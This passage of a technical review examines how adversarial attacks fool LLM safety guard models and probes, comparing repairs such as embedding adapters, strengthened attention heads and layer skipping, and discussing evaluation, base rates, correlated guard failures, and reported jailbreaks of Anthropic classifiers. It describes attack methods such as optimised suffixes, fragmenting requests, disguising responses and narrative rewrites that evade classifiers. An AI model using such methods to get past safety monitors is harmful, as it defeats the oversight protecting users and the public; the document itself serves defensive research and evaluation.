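The embedding adapter alone recovers about 60 of the 90 points that the best version gains. The original weights in all 32 layers stay the same, so those layers can evidently classify most attacked texts correctly when given different embeddings. This is evidence against a fault in the last layers that no earlier change could overcome. It does not show that the fault began in the embeddings, because the adapter helps about as much with inserted text, which leaves the request's own embeddings unchanged, as with word substitution.

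All the repaired versions include the embedding adapter, so attention correction was not tested alone. Lv and colleagues also did not try an adapter of the same size after layer 10 or 20. If that matched the embedding adapter's 66%, the embedding layer would have no special role. Their results for STShield, an earlier defence that adds a token to the model's output to mark an attack, hint at this possibility. It averaged 70% on the same five methods, slightly more than the embedding adapter alone. However, they do not say which weights their version of STShield trained, so this is only a rough comparison between an early and a late repair.

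Their advice to intervene before layer 27 also remains untested. Corrections every 5, 10 or 15 layers all include layer 30, so every version that did better than the embedding adapter also changed attention near the end of the network. The differences between these versions are too small to mean much. All the scores in the ablation are even numbers, which suggests 50 texts per score. The gap between 96% and 97% would then come from one text in 250.

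### Does the adapter remove noise?

Lv and colleagues justify the adapter with a calculation for a small perturbation ε of the embedding. To first order, the adapter turns ε into (I + γJ)ε, where J is the Jacobian of Δ. They conclude that the result is much shorter than ε because γ is below 1 and the bottleneck keeps J small. They write the matrix as γJ − I, but the conclusion fails with either sign, because a small correction leaves most of the noise in place:

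‖(I + γJ)ε‖ ≥ (1 − γ‖J‖) ‖ε‖

If γ‖J‖ is 0.1, at least 90% of the noise remains. To cancel the noise, the correction γJε would have to nearly equal −ε, so it would be about as large as the noise. Training might produce such a correction, but a small γ doesn't guarantee it.

The bottleneck also limits how much noise the adapter can remove. J has a rank of at most 512, so for any given embedding, perturbations in at least 3,584 of the 4,096 dimensions pass through unchanged. On average, a random perturbation has one eighth of its squared length in a given set of 512 dimensions, and removing that part completely would shorten the perturbation by only about 6%. The adapter could still correct the verdict without removing most of the noise, since a few directions may have most of the influence on the output.

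A more basic problem is that the embedding adapter cannot tell whether a text has been attacked. It processes each position separately, before attention has combined any of them, so any given token receives the same correction in every text. After training, the adapter is equivalent to a new embedding table:

E′[t] = E[t] + γΔ(E[t])

If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the adapter cannot restore the original word's vector only in the attacked text, because it gives the synonym the same new vector in harmless texts too. After training, γ is one fixed number for all inputs, although Lv and colleagues describe it as a gate that activates only when it detects an attack or an unusual input. They also claim that clean embeddings pass through unchanged, but this is true only at the start of training, and the version with only this adapter misclassified 6% of clean texts.

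The new table also changes the vectors for the template, including its task description, list of categories and closing instructions. Training could change these vectors in ways that make the guard stricter, or more suspicious of unusual text, without repairing any of the attacked words. Running the adapter on the template's tokens alone, and then on the user's text alone, would show how much each contributes. If running it on the template alone recovered most of the lost accuracy, most of the repair would come from embeddings that the attack never changed.

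### Repairs at different depths in chat models

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, repaired six chat models at several points. They started with 51 pairs of prompts in which a small change of wording turns a harmful request into a harmless one. For every attention head, they compared the weight a that the last position gives to the changed words:

D = average of (a_harmful − a_harmless)

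Harm-detection heads are the heads with the highest values, and most of them are in the early and middle layers. Refusal heads are the heads in later layers whose output points most strongly along the direction that separates refusals from helpful answers. Safety neurons are feed-forward units whose output points in that same direction.

The researchers doubled the output of the top 3% of heads of either kind, or multiplied the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. They then tested the models on harmful requests with optimised suffixes, using Llama Guard to judge the responses. The table gives averages calculated from their results for the six models.

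| Strengthened components | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Harm-detection heads | 66% |
| Refusal heads | 64% |
| Safety neurons | 72% |
| Best combination for each model | 86% |

Strengthening harm detection and strengthening refusal production helped almost equally, which suggests that strengthening one stage can make up for a loss at another. A researcher who had tried only one of them could easily have concluded that the attack damaged that stage.

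Chu and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, in which they optimised new suffixes against each repaired model. On average, 71% of responses were then safe, compared with 43% for the original models. The repair still helped, but much less than one would expect from the 86%, and Gamma-Guard's scores could fall similarly under such a test. Five of the six repaired models also refused more harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The largest rise was in Mistral, from 31.6% to 48.3%.

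Strengthening heads too much can make responses less safe. In Llama 3, doubling the top 3% of both kinds of head led to safe responses to 99% of the attacked requests, but quadrupling them led to safe responses to only 8%. Large changes can disrupt the computation they are meant to support, so a poor result after a strong intervention does not prove that the component was unimportant.

Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, tested a trained repair with a random control. They looked for attention heads involved when one kind of sentence rewriting gets chat models to comply with harmful requests. They used a faster approximation of activation patching to trace the connections that mattered when the rewriting succeeded, then kept the heads that did not appear when the model refused both the original and the rewritten request.

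In Llama 3.1 8B, the rewriting succeeded on 42% of requests. Setting the selected heads to zero lowered this to 29%, while setting random heads to zero changed success rates by only 1 or 2 points. The selected heads therefore contribute to the failure. Park and colleagues next trained a scaling factor for each channel of these heads to make the model refuse. They then fine-tuned the model with the scaling on and removed the scaling afterwards.

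They repeated the procedure with ten heads that were not in any of the traced connections. The last column gives refusals of harmless prompts that are easily mistaken for harmful ones.

| Repair of Llama 3.1 8B | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 28.9% |
| Trained scaling of selected heads | 13% | 66.2% |
| Trained scaling of random heads | 25% | not given here |
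| Scaling and fine-tuning, selected heads | 8% | 66.8% |
| Scaling and fine-tuning, random heads | 5% | 89.0% |

Trained scaling of random heads lowered the attack success rate by 17 points, while zeroing the selected heads lowered it by 13. After fine-tuning, the random-head version stopped slightly more attacks than the selected-head version, but only by refusing nearly nine in ten harmless prompts. Training can therefore make a repair work at a location that had little to do with the fault. The Gamma-Guard adapter is also a trained repair, but it has no random-location control.

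Skipping layers needs no training of the model, but it can damage the model in other ways. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* tests this method on a version of Llama 3.1 8B stripped of its safety training. A small classifier at each layer estimated the probability that the prompt was an attack, and the model skipped the layer when that probability exceeded 0.7. This blocked 78 of 100 attack prompts, and the model still answered 94 of 100 harmless ones normally. Skipping only the attention part of those layers blocked 61 attacks and preserved normal answers to 92 harmless prompts.

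However, the researchers counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent output as a successful block. The results on harmless prompts do not rule out that skipping layers damages the model's output in general, because the classifiers probably made the model skip fewer layers for those prompts. Skipping the same layers for both kinds of prompt, or an equal number of random layers, would be a better control. The researchers warn that a layer can separate attack prompts from harmless ones without causing the harmful answer. The attacks were also mainly role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules, so the result may concern how a chat model follows instructions, which matters less for a guard.

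### Patching the path to the verdict

Chu and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the harm-detection heads influence the refusal heads. For each pair of harmful and harmless prompts, they swapped only the detection heads' output between the two prompts and measured how much of the difference in the refusal heads' activity this explained. For example, if the refusal heads contributed 10 units on the harmful prompt and 2 on the harmless one, an effect of 30% would lower the 10 to 7.6.

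In five of the six models, putting the harmless output into the harmful run explained 19.5% to 34.6% of the difference, and the reverse swap explained 39.4% to 70.6%. So the two kinds of head are causally connected, though much of the signal takes other routes. Llama 3 was the exception, with effects of only 0.7% and 18.2%. Llama Guard 3 belongs to the same model family, so a repair that depends on a few detection heads may not work well for it. These tests compare harmful with harmless prompts, so they show part of the normal route to a refusal but not where an attack interrupts it.

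*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports activation patching on a guard model called Shieldstral but describes the patching as uninformative about the mechanism under study. No one appears to have published a patching test of the embedding-layer explanation for Llama Guard.

Such a test could not simply restore the original words' embeddings at layer 0. That would recreate the clean text and always return the clean verdict. A better test would change only the evidence of harm in the last-token state at an intermediate layer. If v is a harm direction of length 1, the patched state is

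h̃ = h_attacked + (v · h_clean − v · h_attacked) v

This gives the attacked state the clean state's value along v and leaves everything else unchanged. In the earlier example of a late change of verdict, the final margin was 4 for the clean input and −2 for the attacked one. If the attack had removed the evidence of harm by layer 20, the patch at that layer would raise the margin from −2 to 4. If the evidence had survived and the last layers misused it, the patch would leave the margin at −2. Changes of the same size along random directions would show whether any recovery depended on the evidence of harm.

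## What this means for relying on guard models

Operators have to decide how far to trust a guard model's verdicts even though nobody has established why attacks change them. A published accuracy figure measures the guard's performance on one set of texts, and an attacker can write texts outside that set.

### What an accuracy figure promises

If a guard catches 99% of the harmful texts in a test set, it will probably catch about 99% of further texts from the same sources. That is useful to know for users who write without regard to the guard. An attacker, however, can keep trying and needs only one text that works. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the guard, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

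1 − 0.99^k

If a guard model misses 1% of adversarial prompts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting at least one prompt through in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Real attackers can do better because they learn from failed attempts, and a wording that works once may work for many requests.

Fixed test sets also tend to contain attacks designed for other models, and Llama Guard 3 did far better against those than against attacks designed to target it.

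Even among fixed sets, the choice of attack can greatly change how many requests a detector misses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected for further study uses hidden states from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it missed 8.6% of plainly worded requests. When the researchers applied published jailbreak methods to the same requests, the probe missed only 2.4%, so the methods apparently made the requests easier to recognise. But when another model rewrote the requests as narratives, the probe missed 42.5%. The paper calls this set "adaptive red teaming", although the rewriting model received no feedback from the probe. An attack that used such feedback would probably find more failures.

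### What a sound evaluation reports

The Gemini study is still a good example of how to evaluate a guard. Its training, validation and test sets share no prompts, and the researchers kept several kinds of attack out of the training data. They also collected harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how a past security breach happened. The table compares a simple probe, the selected probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a guard.

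| Result | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Narrative rewrites missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
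| Ordinary prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. Fifty tokens that each score 10 raise the average of a 900,000-token prompt by only 0.0006. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, so a long harmless context cannot dilute the score.

Kramár and colleagues also combine all the results into one weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting is reasonable for a company with mostly harmless users. The selected probe's weighted error is 2.64%, but readers can't tell from that figure that the probe misses two in five narrative rewrites. An evaluation should therefore report results for each kind of attack separately, including kinds that the developer left out of training.

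A test of a guard model should also apply the same changes to harmless texts. One probe in the study caught every attack in long prompts, but it also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The published jailbreaks and narrative rewrites have no harmless counterparts, so part of the selected probe's success on jailbreaks may come from recognising their unusual form. Harmless edits also give a baseline for how often verdicts flip, since ordinary paraphrases can flip many verdicts without any attacker.

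The results of an adaptive test should include a description of the attacker as well as a success rate. An attacker who sees only whether the system blocked a request has a harder task than one who has the guard's weights. The number of attempts also matters, as does whether the attacks targeted the final version of the guard or an earlier one.

### When almost every request is harmless

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A guard with 95% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate produces

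0.95 × 1,000 = 950 true flags

0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 false flags

Only 8.7% of the guard model's flags are correct. If the false-alarm rate is cut to 0.05%, about 500 false flags remain and roughly two in three flags are correct.

The same arithmetic makes a successful attack hard to notice. If new attacks lower detection from 95% to 50%, the original guard's total flags fall from 10,940 to 10,490, about 4%. An operator who monitors only the volume of flags could easily mistake that for ordinary variation.

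Many guard models flag far more than 1% of real traffic. Alibaba AAIG's *PGuard* (2026) compares several on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that the paper treats as harmless. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B in its strict setting flagged 13.0% of the prompts, and WildGuard flagged 5.5%. Both flagged less than 1% of Alpaca, a set of simple instructions. Some of the WildChat flags may be correct, because real users sometimes break content policies. But if all were false, a 13% rate would mean about 130,000 false flags per million requests. Gamma-Guard's repair of Llama Guard 3 misclassified 8% of clean texts, and the same rate on harmless requests would mean about 80,000 false flags per million.

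### When two guards miss the same texts

Adding a second guard helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose each of two filters misses a share p of harmful texts, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and independent errors, this is 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is

0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.02625

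or about 2.6%. The second filter then stops only about half of what the first lets through, instead of 95%. False alarms behave differently. If each filter flags 1% of harmless texts and either flag blocks the request, independent filters block 1.99% of them, while filters with a correlation of 0.5 block about 1.5%.

Operators can't use a correlation from a fixed test set to predict how two guards will perform together under attack, because an attacker can search for texts that both miss. The correlation is still a reason to avoid pairing guards that are too similar, and perhaps to avoid a guard built on the same base model as the chat model.

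The best evidence on shared failures comes from chat models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 attack prompts through 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To measure similarity, they recorded each model's last-token states for 10,000 harmless prompts and checked how often two models placed the same prompts close together. They then tested how well an attack's strength against one model predicted its success against the other.

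The prediction was consistently good for very similar models, but it was also good for some dissimilar ones. The paper reports 380 pairs, but both measures are the same in either direction, so only 190 are distinct. Similar models also tend to share training data and safety training, which could explain some of the pattern. However, when Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, the two became more similar and attacks transferred between them more often.

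All these tests measured whether a chat model gave a harmful answer. Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B may fail on the same inputs because they share a base model, but the tests didn't check this. A direct test would run the same attacked inputs through both models and compare how often both fail with the product of their separate failure rates.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared three of Anthropic's safety classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges written by human attackers. One was a probe inside Claude Sonnet 4, the model being protected, and the other two were separate models. The two separate classifiers ranked the exchanges more alike than the probe and the better separate classifier did. Combining that better classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers. So adding a detector inside the protected model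 can improve an external guard more than adding a second external guard, even when the detectors have similar training data. The evidence is limited because the researchers used the test data to choose the weights for each combination, and because they compared whole rankings instead of the attacks each detector missed.

### How Anthropic's classifiers developed

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's approach, which trains classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a set of written rules about allowed and forbidden content. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked the response as it was generated. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system used 23% more computation and refused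 0.38% of real traffic.

Attackers exploited the fact that the two classifiers worked separately. Some split a request into harmless-looking fragments, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier could not interpret it without the prompt. The next design therefore used an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the response together with the prompt. To save computation, the researchers then added a less demanding classifier that screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones.

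In the latest version, a linear probe does the screening. It reads the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for these exchanges is

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

where each z is a logit. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so the classifier can overrule a suspicious probe. It cannot correct a miss by the probe, because it never receives those exchanges.

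The researchers tested each design with paid attackers, who tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Cost is relative to the older two-classifier design.

| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
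|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear. It is less clear that the probe improves robustness, because the tests found so few vulnerabilities. If the last system were no better than the two-stage cascade, a test of this size would still find one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one, which is stronger but still modest evidence of progress. These comparisons are also imperfect because the systems protected different chat models and the payment rules changed between tests.

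The paper compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new methods. The 0.05% comes from a month of scoring real traffic in a trial, and it includes any correct refusals.

### Other systems in use

Google also runs probes in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed these probes. On their test data, the selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model used as a guard. Passing the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, though the error bars overlap. OpenAI also uses a cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first stage detects sensitive topics, such as biology, rather than attacks.

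*PGuard* is Alibaba's detector for the internal states of Qwen models. Its best versions reached an average F1 score of 0.836 on prompts, compared with 0.834 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. It slowed the output of a 122-billion-parameter chat model by at most about 2.3%, whereas running a second large guard model raised the total computing resources needed to as much as 2.7 times those of the chat model alone. On a set of jailbreak prompts, adding an external guard to review PGuard's flags raised the overall score from 95.2 to 96.7. All of that gain came from removing false alarms, because the external guard received only the prompts PGuard had flagged.

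### What happened to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, show how a cautious threshold can make a model less useful. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, cutting these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session by the cybersecurity classifiers in the coding tool Claude Code, partly because a policy change allows the new model to look for software vulnerabilities. Neither percentage measures how many attacks get through.

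Outside tests before the launch gave mixed results. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that one external partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques in single-message cyberattack requests, and none worked. Trajectory Labs tested the same safeguards on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and found a failure that a fixed list of known techniques would have missed. After five days of repeated attempts with purpose-built software, the group got the model to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser.

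After Claude Fable 5 launched, Amazon researchers found another way past its safeguards, and the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on the model, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic details Claude Fable 5 cybersecurity safeguards*. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use that method. Because this figure covers only one known attack, it is of little use for predicting how well the safeguards will block the next one.

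The episode also showed that there is no common way to compare jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are working on a severity scale based on how much capability an attack unlocks, across how many tasks, and how easy the attack is to find and to use. Such a scale would be more informative than a success rate alone, which counts trivial and dangerous lapses equally.

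### Why layered guards are still worth having

A guard can be useful without stopping every attack. Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that probably nobody can completely prevent universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. The company aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. The one high-risk vulnerability in the latest Constitutional Classifiers took 30 hours to find. Many casual attackers would give up long before that, and repeated failed attempts may let the operator notice the account.

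Attacks that get past a guard can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that fragment the request and disguise the response. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Operators can't count on this loss because it varies between attacks, but it does make the attacks less useful.

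Probes can add an extra layer with only a few percent more computation. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the second filter in the earlier example halves the number of missed attacks, which makes the extra layer worthwhile provided false alarms stay low.

### Why a verdict cannot carry a safety claim alone

A claim that users cannot get dangerous help from a model must hold against even the most successful attacker, but tests can only sample attackers. SC Media reports that a private bug bounty for Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none of which jailbroke the model. If these were independent attempts by similar people, the true success rate could be as high as 0.15% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would have a 78% chance of producing at least one success. This calculation does not cover attackers who use better methods than the participants did.

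Anthropic's two-stage cascade can also be jailbroken. No participant in the paid tests found an attack that drew answers to all eight questions in near-full detail, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. Kramár and colleagues say that their own methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

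These classifiers are also among the most heavily tested in use, and the tests cover narrow subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. An open guard model such as Llama Guard has to judge many kinds of harm, and anyone can download its weights and search for failures without the operator noticing. High accuracy on a public benchmark is much weaker support for a safety claim about such a guard.

Developers already treat guard models as one safeguard among several. In its report on protections against weapons misuse, Anthropic lists classifiers alongside offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. Each of these can limit the damage when the guard is wrong, but only if it does not depend on the guard's verdict. Monitoring that reviews only the conversations the guard flagged, for instance, would miss every attack it labelled safe.
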